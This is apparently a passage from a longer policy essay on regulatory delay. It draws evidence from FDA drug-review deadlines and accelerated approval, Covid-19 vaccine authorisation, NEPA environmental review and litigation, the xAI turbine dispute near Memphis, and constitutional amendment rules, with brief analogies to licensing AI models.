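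American regulators learned what thalidomide would have done in the United States only because other countries sold it while Kelsey waited, and it injured children there. If every country had waited without testing the drug for harm in pregnancy, the delay would only have postponed those injuries. When a company releases an AI model in most countries on the same day, regulators can't make this kind of comparison, and cautious countries have no time to learn from the others.

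## What happened when drug reviews were speeded up

Since 1992 the United States has shortened the wait for new drugs in several ways. Each change removed a particular part of the delay, and the effect on patients gives some idea of whether that part had been useful. Harm to patients should have increased if the time had been producing information, but not if applications had simply been waiting to be reviewed.

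### Deadlines for reviewers

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to reduce the backlog of drug applications. Companies pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire more reviewers, and in return it promises to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for ordinary drugs (10 since 1997) and six months for "priority" drugs that offer a significant improvement. The act left clinical trials unchanged. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the average review time as 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

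In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems. FDA economists replied that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the FDA's records had errors too. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had a severe safety problem. That is only about 13 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result.

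*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covers a larger set of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Before the deadlines existed, the FDA was less likely to approve a priority drug in the sixth month of review than in the fourth or the eighth. After they were introduced, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply once the deadline had passed. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

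Carpenter and his co-authors got similar results when they compared drugs approved near the deadline with ones approved at the same stage of review before the law. This suggests that risky drugs don't cluster at the deadline only because difficult applications take longest. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found the same pattern where no law set a date. Regulators around the world approve more drugs at the end of a month, before national holidays and in December, and those drugs are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

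Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the final steps of a review. Their data on advisory committees suggest that reviewers facing a deadline spend too little time on the label and on plans for managing known risks. If so, the FDA could avoid some of the harm and keep most of the time it saved by allowing a few more weeks at the end. In 2012 the agency and the industry agreed to start the review clock two months later for drugs with a new active ingredient.

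In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the deadlines was worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies, or 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 each. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The benefit estimate is based on what people paid for the drugs, so Senator Nelson's objection to Peltzman, that sales do not measure medical value, applies here too.

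The harm is even less certain, mainly because estimates for one drug, Vioxx, vary widely. Merck sold this arthritis painkiller from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it caused heart attacks. Philipson's group attributed 1,349 deaths to it, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. The agency warns against using these reports to calculate how often a harm occurs, since most cases go unreported. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared patients in a Californian health plan and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of them were fatal, as Graham assumed, and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the lower estimate comes to about 627,000 life-years. Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model.

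Even if Graham was right, the deadlines are to blame only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. On the lower estimate, faster review would have to account for 22% to 49% of the loss to cancel its benefits, which seems a lot. The strongest early warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients whose results appeared in 2000, after the FDA had approved the drug. A longer review of the original application would not have produced those results. The FDA then took until 2002 to change the label, while patients went on taking Vioxx.

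### Approval on early signs of benefit

The FDA also created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from patients with deadly diseases. It shortens the trials themselves by letting a company sell a drug for a serious illness once the drug shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators think will probably predict a real benefit. Tumour shrinkage is a common example. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug fails. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that patients get important drugs about three years earlier this way.

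Surrogates vary a great deal in quality. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood turned out to predict survival well, and early access to HIV drugs saved many lives. Tumour shrinkage is less reliable. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of 46 cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had been shown to improve survival or quality of life, 19 had not, and seven had no results. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without evidence of either benefit. In the wider study, most conversions relied on another surrogate.

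Accelerated approval also means that companies can benefit when their trials run late. Before approval, a company loses money every month that its trial is delayed. Afterwards it is already selling the drug, and the trial can only confirm what it tells doctors or lead to the drug being withdrawn. In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) found that 54 of the 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021 were late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

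A failed trial did not always end sales either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers non-cancer drugs from 1992 to 2018. Nine of 86 confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, affecting eight uses. Only one of the eight was withdrawn because of the failure, more than 11 years after approval. Some of the others had a second trial that succeeded. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for more than three years after its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, while its maker contested the withdrawal.

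The most notorious case is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because they looked likely to fail, then reported that one of them had shown a small benefit at a high dose. In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers accepted that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The following June the agency approved the drug anyway because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked its advisers to vote on that reasoning. The agency gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial.

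Medicare then paid for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials, which restored much of the wait that the FDA had waived. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, found problems with three of 24 accelerated approvals, including Aduhelm and Makena. FDA records listed 13 meetings with Biogen about Aduhelm, but congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. The inspector general's sample was small, but it suggests that Aduhelm was unusual.

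In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before early approval, ordered companies to report progress every six months, and clarified how the agency can withdraw a drug that fails. The first power addresses the change in incentives most directly. Tibau and colleagues examined 102 cancer drug uses that had moved from early to full approval. The move took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at early approval, compared with 5.6 years when it was not. Part of the gap may reflect more diligent companies starting trials earlier. Drugs with large benefits also reached full approval faster, so a long wait is a mildly bad sign about the drug.

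### The Covid-19 vaccines

Researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and on 11 December the FDA authorised a vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccines normally take years to develop. Earlier work on related viruses gave scientists a head start, but much of the time saved came from carrying out steps at the same time.

| Step | Usual practice | Practice in 2020 |
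|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Finish one, then plan the next | Phases overlapped, and Pfizer's second and third formed one trial |
| Manufacturing | Expand after the trials succeed | Companies made doses before they had results, often with government money |
| Review | Submit a complete application | Companies sent data in batches, and reviewers began early |
| Main trial | Large, with a placebo group | The same |
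| Follow-up before sale | Usually six months or more | A median of at least two months after the last dose |

The first three changes mostly put money at risk. A company usually waits for one phase to finish before paying for the next, because most products fail and a factory for a failed vaccine is worthless. Waiting lets the company see results before spending more, but it benefits patients only by ensuring that early safety results come before large trials. Researchers kept that order, giving the vaccines to small groups before offering them to tens of thousands of people.

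The main test of the Covid-19 vaccines stayed almost intact. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, and its final analysis came after 170 of them had developed Covid-19, eight in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of about 95%. A vaccine trial has to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill, which happened quickly in the autumn of 2020. The same trial for a rare disease would have taken much longer, however many reviewers the FDA had.

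Regulators deliberately shortened only one informative part of the delay, the follow-up after vaccination, and they kept the portion of it they thought mattered most. Serious reactions to vaccines usually begin within about six weeks, so the FDA asked for two months of follow-up data. The White House resisted because the requirement made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The FDA's decision also did harm, as thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every week by the time the vaccine arrived.

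As with other drugs, some harms were too rare for the trials to catch. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six of nearly seven million recipients developed an unusual kind of blood clot. They found the problem because they were monitoring vaccinated people closely, and they could stop the injections within days.

In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with Covid-19 without good trial evidence. It revoked the authorisation in June, after a large British trial found no benefit. The vaccine decision was also fast, but the FDA waited for a trial that could have shown that the vaccine did not work.

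### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA, then under Commissioner Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would cut a review from 10–12 months to one or two months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes how they worked. A product had to serve at least one national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, moving production to the United States or lowering prices. Its maker could submit data in stages and talk to reviewers more often. A council of senior staff discussed the reviewers' recommendation, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same.

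By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The approved drugs included the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness, a new weight-loss pill and a cholesterol pill. Some were familiar products, such as a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, for which reviewers already had years of data. A fast decision on such a drug is weak evidence of how safely the FDA could review an unfamiliar one quickly.

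Criticism so far has been about process. Companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices, appeared to get preferential treatment. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denied this. Career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug with a voucher, without taking it to the council, on a normal timeline for breakthrough cancer drugs.

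Nobody can yet say whether the short reviews let dangerous drugs through. The approvals are recent, and Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. Delays for other applicants are easier to foresee, because moving one application to the front of the queue pushes the rest back unless the agency adds reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the FDA was still short of staff after a large number of employees left the year before.

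### Routes around the review

Some sellers have reached patients without full FDA review, a form of leakage. American law lets pharmacists compound drugs, or mix medicines themselves, without FDA approval of the result. They normally can't make what is essentially a copy of a commercial drug, but they may while that drug is on the FDA's shortage list. Semaglutide, the ingredient in Wegovy, and tirzepatide, a rival from Eli Lilly, both went on the list in 2022.

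Compounders and online clinics sold copies of semaglutide and tirzepatide for a fraction of the brand price. In 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, estimated that about a million Americans were using the copies. By the end of July 2025 the FDA had received 605 reports of harm involving compounded semaglutide and 545 involving compounded tirzepatide. As with Vioxx, such reports can't show how often harm occurs. Some involved patients who measured doses from a vial and took several times the intended amount. Approved versions mostly came in pens that prevent this mistake.

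The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in late 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, then gave compounders a few months to stop copying the drugs. An industry group sued, and a federal judge in Texas refused to let the copying continue during the case. Many sellers switched to "personalised" versions with an unusual dose or an added vitamin, which the law allows when a patient needs one. The shortage exception was meant to be temporary, but the sellers had gained a million customers and so had a reason to look for a permanent one.

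Laboratory-developed tests are an older and much larger gap. These are medical tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying as kits. For decades the FDA said it had authority over them but mostly chose not to use it. Some are hospital tests for rare diseases, which no company would find worth submitting for approval. The blood-testing company Theranos also offered most of its tests as laboratory-developed tests, and later had to void two years of results from its own machines.

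The FDA first proposed detailed oversight of laboratories' tests in 2014. In 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in controls on roughly 80,000 existing tests over four years. A federal judge struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that a laboratory's test is a service and outside the FDA's powers over medical devices. Because the FDA was trying to control tests already in use, the delay of more than a decade held back the regulator and not the laboratories.

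Covid-19 testing shows that closing such a gap can also cause harm. In February 2020 emergency rules required laboratories to seek FDA authorisation for their own coronavirus tests, just as the government's test turned out to be faulty. University laboratories that could have been testing patients were applying for authorisation until the FDA relaxed the rule at the end of the month. In March it went further and let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation. So many inaccurate tests appeared that in May the agency began requiring evidence again.

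### Information and queueing

Waiting was informative when it showed what happened to patients, such as whether volunteers caught Covid-19 or cancer patients lived longer. Extra reviewers can't speed this up, although a larger trial sometimes can. When regulators accepted a surrogate measure instead, about half of the cancer uses with a result failed to show a benefit that patients would notice. The months between trial phases mainly protected companies' money, and a government willing to pay for failures could remove most of that delay.

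Time in a reviewer's queue carries no information, and a small change in staffing can have a large effect on it. In the simplest queueing model, where applications arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from arrival to decision is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews a team can complete in a year and λ is the number of applications it receives. A team that can complete ten and receives nine takes a year on average, although each review needs only about five weeks of work. With 10% more capacity the average falls to six months, and with 5% less it rises to two years. Real reviews are more complicated, but this explains how the user fees could save so much time without any reviewer reading faster. It also means that vacancies at the FDA could bring the old delays back without making any drug safer.

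The reviewer's work lies in between. Reading an application produces no new data on the drug's effects, but the reviewer may notice what the company missed or left out, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The evidence on deadlines suggests that the last few weeks of this work are worth protecting from being rushed. An agency that licensed AI models could easily do the opposite, leaving models to wait months for one of a few qualified testers, who would then have to finish in a week.

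## Case files and court records from environmental review

Environmental review in the United States ends with a document, whereas an FDA drug review ends with approval or refusal. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they build, fund or permit it. An agency that has done the study can still choose the most damaging option. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, quote the Supreme Court's statement that the law "does not mandate particular results". Whether a project gets its permits depends on other laws, such as the Clean Water Act. NEPA can therefore improve a decision only through the information, objections and expense that come with the delay.

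### How a review works

An agency first decides how much study a proposal needs.

| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The proposal belongs to a type that the agency has already judged harmless | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | The agency is unsure whether the effects are significant | Nearly 5% |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency expects significant effects | Less than 1% |

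The shares are rough estimates from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as nobody keeps a central count. Ruple and Race use them to estimate that agencies complete about 51,300 reviews a year. If an assessment finds significant effects, the agency must prepare a full impact statement unless it adds measures to reduce them.

To prepare an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what it should study. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including leaving things as they are. The public comments on the draft, the agency responds in a final statement, and at least 30 days later it issues its decision. Anyone with a sufficient stake who thinks the study is inadequate can sue, and a judge can halt the project until the agency fixes it.

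Congress did not discuss lawsuits over environmental reviews when it passed the National Environmental Policy Act. These lawsuits began in earnest in 1971, after a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland that judges should check closely whether agencies had followed the act's review procedure.

### Whether review changes decisions

Agencies often alter a proposal during the review. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the US Geological Survey, examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period and concluded that public comments had led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies revised the alternatives in 78 statements and gave comments as the reason in 69 of them. They also revised their plans for reducing harm in 45 statements and switched to a new preferred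 option in 21, crediting comments every time.

The percentages are slightly inconsistent, because the 69 statements with revised alternatives make up 64% of the total, more than the share with any substantive change. A larger problem is that the evidence consists of the agencies' own explanations. Agencies must respond to comments, and a record of having listened is useful if someone sues, so they have a reason to credit the public with changes. The figures also don't show whether the changes helped the environment, since a company can ask for looser conditions in its comments.

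Ruple and Capone first studied impact statements for large oil and gas projects in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. The approved projects were expected to disturb less land and emit less nitrogen oxide than the original proposals, and the reductions were larger when the agency had considered more alternatives. Their second study, *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, covered 16 plans for managing federal land in the same states. (FLPMA is a law on managing federal land.) The final plans put more land under protective conditions than the existing rules did, without significantly changing the expected number of jobs or oil and gas wells.

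These findings are weaker than they look. Ruple and Capone tested 14 measures on at most 16 plans, and tested only for reductions in harm. If review had no effect on any measure and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 51% chance of at least one significant improvement. The figures are also the agency's forecasts, not measured outcomes. A company that expects an agency to cut its proposal may also ask for more than it wants at the start.

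The land plans also show that NEPA review, which usually delays construction, can delay protection. The new plans were stricter than the old ones, so the looser rules stayed in force during every year of study.

A third approach found little change. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare the topics in draft statements, public comments and final statements for water and energy projects. Draft and final statements had much the same balance of topics, which casts doubt on the idea that comments provide new information. But an agency could move a pipeline away from a river without writing any more or less about rivers, so this method would miss many of the changes that Stava and colleagues counted. The two studies are compatible if comments alter a project's details but seldom its purpose.

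None of the three designs compares reviewed projects with similar projects that had no review, so they cannot easily separate the effect of review from other reasons companies change their plans, such as prices, engineering problems and other environmental laws. The designs can also miss benefits, as when a sponsor shrinks a project to avoid a full impact statement, or nobody proposes a project because the damage would be too embarrassing to publish. William Wardell could compare American drug approval with the British system, but NEPA has covered every federal agency since 1970. A researcher could compare projects that only just needed a full statement with similar ones that only just avoided it, but this would require good records of the smaller reviews, which most agencies have not kept.

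### How long reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), publishes official figures on how long environmental reviews take. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures the time from the notice of intent to the final statement. Reviews have become faster in recent years.

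| Year of the final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Some reviews took much longer than the median. Over the whole period, agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A developer deciding whether to start a project has to consider the possibility of a very long review as well as the typical case.

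The timings exclude work before the notice and the wait for a decision afterward, which had a median of 2.8 months. They include periods when the agency had stopped work because the sponsor ran out of money or changed the design. They also leave out cancelled and unfinished reviews, so a year in which agencies finished their easy cases would look fast.

The direct expense of environmental review is modest for a large project. The Department of Energy spent an average of $5.8 million on each impact statement between 2003 and 2012, and $110,000 on each assessment. Bennon and Wilson (2023) report these figures in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, but argue that the indirect costs matter more and are almost impossible to measure. They also think many researchers apply a double standard, accepting without proof that studying harm leads agencies to do less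 of it while dismissing the costs of delay because nobody has proved that NEPA caused them.

Defenders of the law argue that the review itself seldom holds up a project. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* describes a survey of more than 40 documents that attributes most delays to understaffed agencies, poor coordination and missing funds. It also cites a study of the Forest Service in which assessments and impact statements took up about a fifth of the time needed to carry out a project. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, and forest-thinning plans are not much like power lines, but its explanation is plausible. As with drug applications, an impact statement produces no information while it waits for a specialist to become free.

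### How often opponents sue

Ruple and Race found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 decisions in court, and concluded that critics may have overstated the burden. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 100 of 355 large energy and transport projects, or 28%. For solar projects, the rate was nearly two-thirds. The studies use different denominators:

| What the researchers counted | Share that opponents challenged |
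|---|---|
| All reviews, including exclusions (Ruple and Race) | 0.22% |
| Final impact statements that led to a court ruling (Ruple and Race) | 16% |
| Impact statements that opponents challenged (Adelman and Glicksman) | 20% |
| Large energy and transport projects with impact statements (Bennon and Wilson) | 28% |
| Transmission lines in that group | 31% |
| Wind projects | 38% |
| Pipelines | 50% |
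| Solar projects | Nearly two-thirds |

Adelman and Glicksman's *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* counts fewer than 100 NEPA cases a year in the district courts, about half of them challenging full impact statements. Fifty cases equal about one in a thousand of the 51,300 reviews, but about one in five of the impact statements. The first ratio helps in judging whether NEPA is overloading the courts, but a company planning a solar farm on federal land needs the last row of the table.

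The remaining differences come from which cases each study counted. Bennon and Wilson searched for cases that settled or ended without a written ruling, which Ruple and Race's 16% leaves out. Eleven of Bennon and Wilson's 100 projects faced suits only under laws other than NEPA, so the rate for NEPA alone is about 25%. The "one in 450" figure is uncertain because it is based on the assumption that the draft and final impact statements published each year make up 1% of all reviews. If the share were 2%, the rate would be about one in 225.

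Researchers disagree about what motivates the suits. Environmental groups won 35% of their cases in the district courts, compared with 16% for other plaintiffs, and Adelman and Glicksman take this as a sign that the groups sue on the merits and not just to cause delay. But in their data the outcome also depends on who hears the case and when. Plaintiffs were 2.8 times more likely to win under President George W. Bush than under President Obama, and almost twice as likely before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. A group that wants only to delay a project can benefit even from a case it loses.

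### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Courts usually defer to an agency's conclusions but are stricter about effects or alternatives it failed to study. Bennon and Wilson describe the result as a game of cat and mouse. Opponents look for something the agency has left out, and the agency protects itself by studying everything, which officials call "litigation proofing". In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages. Statements on disputed projects can now run to thousands of pages, although since 1978 official guidance has recommended a limit of 150 pages for ordinary projects.

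Part of the delay therefore depends on how likely someone is to sue rather than how much harm the project might do. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full statement.

Litigation proofing can easily take more time than it saves. The median Forest Service case lasted 534 days, or about 17.5 months. If opponents sue over 28% of projects and every suit holds up its project for that long, lawsuits add about five months to the average project. An agency that spends an extra year on every statement would lose time overall, even if the extra work prevented every suit. The same calculation gives an average delay of about 11 months for solar projects, so an extra year of work would nearly break even. But most suits don't stop work for as long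 as they last. From 2001 to 2013 there were about 115 suits a year and 32 court orders halting projects.

Rushing a review can also make it take longer. Ruple and Capone found that drafts prepared on a fast schedule were more likely to need a supplement, and that the supplements took far more time than the fast schedule had saved. Ruple and Race found fewer suits against agencies that spent longer on their statements. This evidence is weaker because the agencies do different things. The Federal Highway Administration, for example, takes a long time and faces few suits, but it may face few because many people want roads.

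The same incentives could affect AI developers. If a law required them to publish risk assessments and let courts check mainly for missing topics, they would probably write very long assessments. A regulator could weaken that incentive by judging whether developers' tests were good enough to change a release decision.

### Clean energy

Solar and wind projects are among the most heavily litigated in Bennon and Wilson's data, although they reduce pollution. NEPA applies to many of them because they need federal land or a federal permit, and the law doesn't set an easier test for projects with environmental benefits. Some of the objections are genuine, since a solar farm can destroy the habitat of a rare desert animal.

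NEPA requires review of new federal actions, so a coal plant that already has its permits can usually keep running without a new environmental impact statement, while the solar farm that might replace it waits for one. Even a study that accurately compared the habitat lost by building with the emissions caused by waiting would take time, and the coal plant would keep running in the meantime.

Lawsuits don't seem to stop most of these projects. Energy sectors that rely more on private money had more suits and more cancellations than publicly funded transport, but also shorter reviews and more completed projects. By autumn 2022, sponsors had completed 47% of the projects in the data and formally cancelled 14%, while the rest were under construction or still in planning. The data include only projects that reached a final statement, so they leave out projects that sponsors abandoned earlier.

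### Changes since 2023

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and it made the recommended page limits law. The fall in the median time to 2.2 years is not good evidence that the deadlines worked, because agencies began many of the statements they finished in 2024 before the act passed. The council said it would need more time or better statistical methods to measure the effect. Agencies might also do more of the work before the official clock starts, which would shorten the recorded time without helping the sponsor. Drug review deadlines produced a rush of approvals just before each deadline, and nobody has yet checked whether impact statements show the same pattern.

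In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules, parts of which dated from 1978, and left each agency to write its own procedures. Several agencies dropped the requirement to publish a draft for comment. This might save months, but it removes the stage where, according to Stava and colleagues, many of the changes originate.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had rejected the project's environmental impact statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, because it gave too little detail on the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The justices unanimously reversed. They held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it doesn't regulate, and that judges should defer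 to its choices about how much to cover.

This ruling addresses the cause of litigation proofing, since an agency that can safely leave topics out has less reason to study everything. It also allows an agency to ignore some of the largest effects. For example, the main environmental effect of an oil railway may well come from other companies extracting and burning the oil.

Two months later Congress created paid fast review. If a sponsor pays 125% of a review's expected cost, the agency must finish an assessment in 180 days or an impact statement in a year. At the Department of Energy's old average cost of $5.8 million, the fee would be about $7.3 million, which is little for the sponsor of a billion-dollar plant. As with the FDA's vouchers, other applicants will wait longer unless the agency adds staff.

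Congress went much further in late 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The House then approved it, and Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The act limits the scope and length of reviews and the time for lawsuits, makes permits harder to revoke, and requires data centres to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Its supporters included oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

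The strongest objections concern lawsuits and permits. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on the bill as senators introduced it, Bookbinder (2026) reports that opponents would have 150 days to sue over a review, down from six years. He doesn't think this matters much, because most groups that have followed a review are ready to sue quickly. He is more worried that the government could never make a project's federal permits stricter, whatever happened later. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to House leaders after the Senate vote, a group of legal scholars say that developers could build projects even when the approval had broken environmental law. They add that developers could sue to speed up an approval, while affected communities could not get a court to pause a project over a faulty review.

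If they are right, the act shifts the wait from builders to the people who object to them. Democrats wanted permits to be harder to revoke to protect wind and solar projects from an administration that had tried to block them. But the same protection covers a gas plant that proves more harmful than expected. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, a permit that nobody can tighten later calls for more study beforehand, yet the act gives agencies less time for it.

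### Gas turbines near Memphis

Federal review applies only when a builder needs a federal decision. A company that puts a data centre on private land and generates its own electricity may need only local and state permits. Its power plant may need a Clean Air Act permit, but state or local agencies usually issue those, and Congress exempted decisions under that act from NEPA.

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. Local officials at first treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no air permit. In July 2025, about a year later, the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them.

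The company then installed more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply a second data centre called Colossus 2. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed and began running 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. By late October, the court had not ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

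The Clean Air Act requires prior approval, but the company argued that its turbines were exempt as "mobile sources". Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 30 October, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows the case. The last turbine in the complaint had started running more than ten months earlier. If the allegations are true, the company turned prior approval into after-the-fact control by going ahead without it, leaving its neighbours to wait for the courts.

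The federal government did not enforce the rule either. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit on constitutional grounds, and Brown refused on 19 October. Days later, the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when regulators don't, so the dispute is partly about whether anyone outside the government can make a company wait. When xAI sought to pause the case, it told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok models to choose targets. An AI company with military customers could make the same argument against a safety review.

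xAI's schedule makes the temptation easy to see. Regulators can take up to a year to decide on a major air permit, and the complaint describes a plant that went up in about five months. A faster permit office would reduce the incentive to start without permission, as would a penalty larger than the profit from starting early. Shorter reviews under NEPA would do neither, because NEPA did not apply.

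People who have no early say in a project may try to block all projects like it. The legal scholars report that in November 2026 voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centres. A local ban is cruder than a review because it can stop a well-designed data centre as well as a dirty one, and a company can avoid it by building in the next county.

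## Comparing constitutions that are hard and easy to change

A federal permit that nobody can later make stricter is a small example of entrenchment. Constitutions are the largest example, and countries have written enough of them since 1789 for researchers to compare those that are easy to amend with those that are hard to amend. Because a waiting period for amendments delays anyone who wants to change the existing rules, it protects citizens from a government that wants more power, but it also holds back reformers when an existing rule is harmful.

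### How constitutions slow change

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Supermajority | Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers of parliament |
| Approval by several bodies | The United States requires two-thirds of each house of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
| Referendum | Ireland requires both houses of parliament to pass an amendment, then a majority of voters |
| Election before the final vote | Sweden's parliament must pass the same text twice, with an election in between |
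| A period with no amendments | Bolivia's constitution of 1828 barred any amendment until 1838 |

A compulsory election between proposing and adopting an amendment makes every majority wait, however large, and lets voters remove it before it can finish, whereas a supermajority rule delays only a party that is short of votes. In Sweden the proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before the election. In Norway, members file a proposal in one parliament, and only the next parliament can vote on it, by a two-thirds majority and without rewording it. Greece also combines an election with a supermajority, requiring three-fifths of parliament in one vote and a simple majority in the other. Sweden and Norway fix the proposal before the wait begins, the condition under which waiting helped people in the experiments on cooling off. In Greece the first parliament decides only which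 provisions need revising, and the next one settles their content.

### What timing rules are for

Rules about when a law can pass or take effect are common, but legal scholars had written little about them before Gersen and Posner (2007). *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* argues that legislatures use these rules, and should, to restrain self-interested lawmakers and to reduce the damage from bad deliberation, such as voting in a panic. For example, under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to raise their own pay, but the raise can't take effect until after the next House election. James Madison proposed this amendment in 1789, and the states took 203 years to ratify it.

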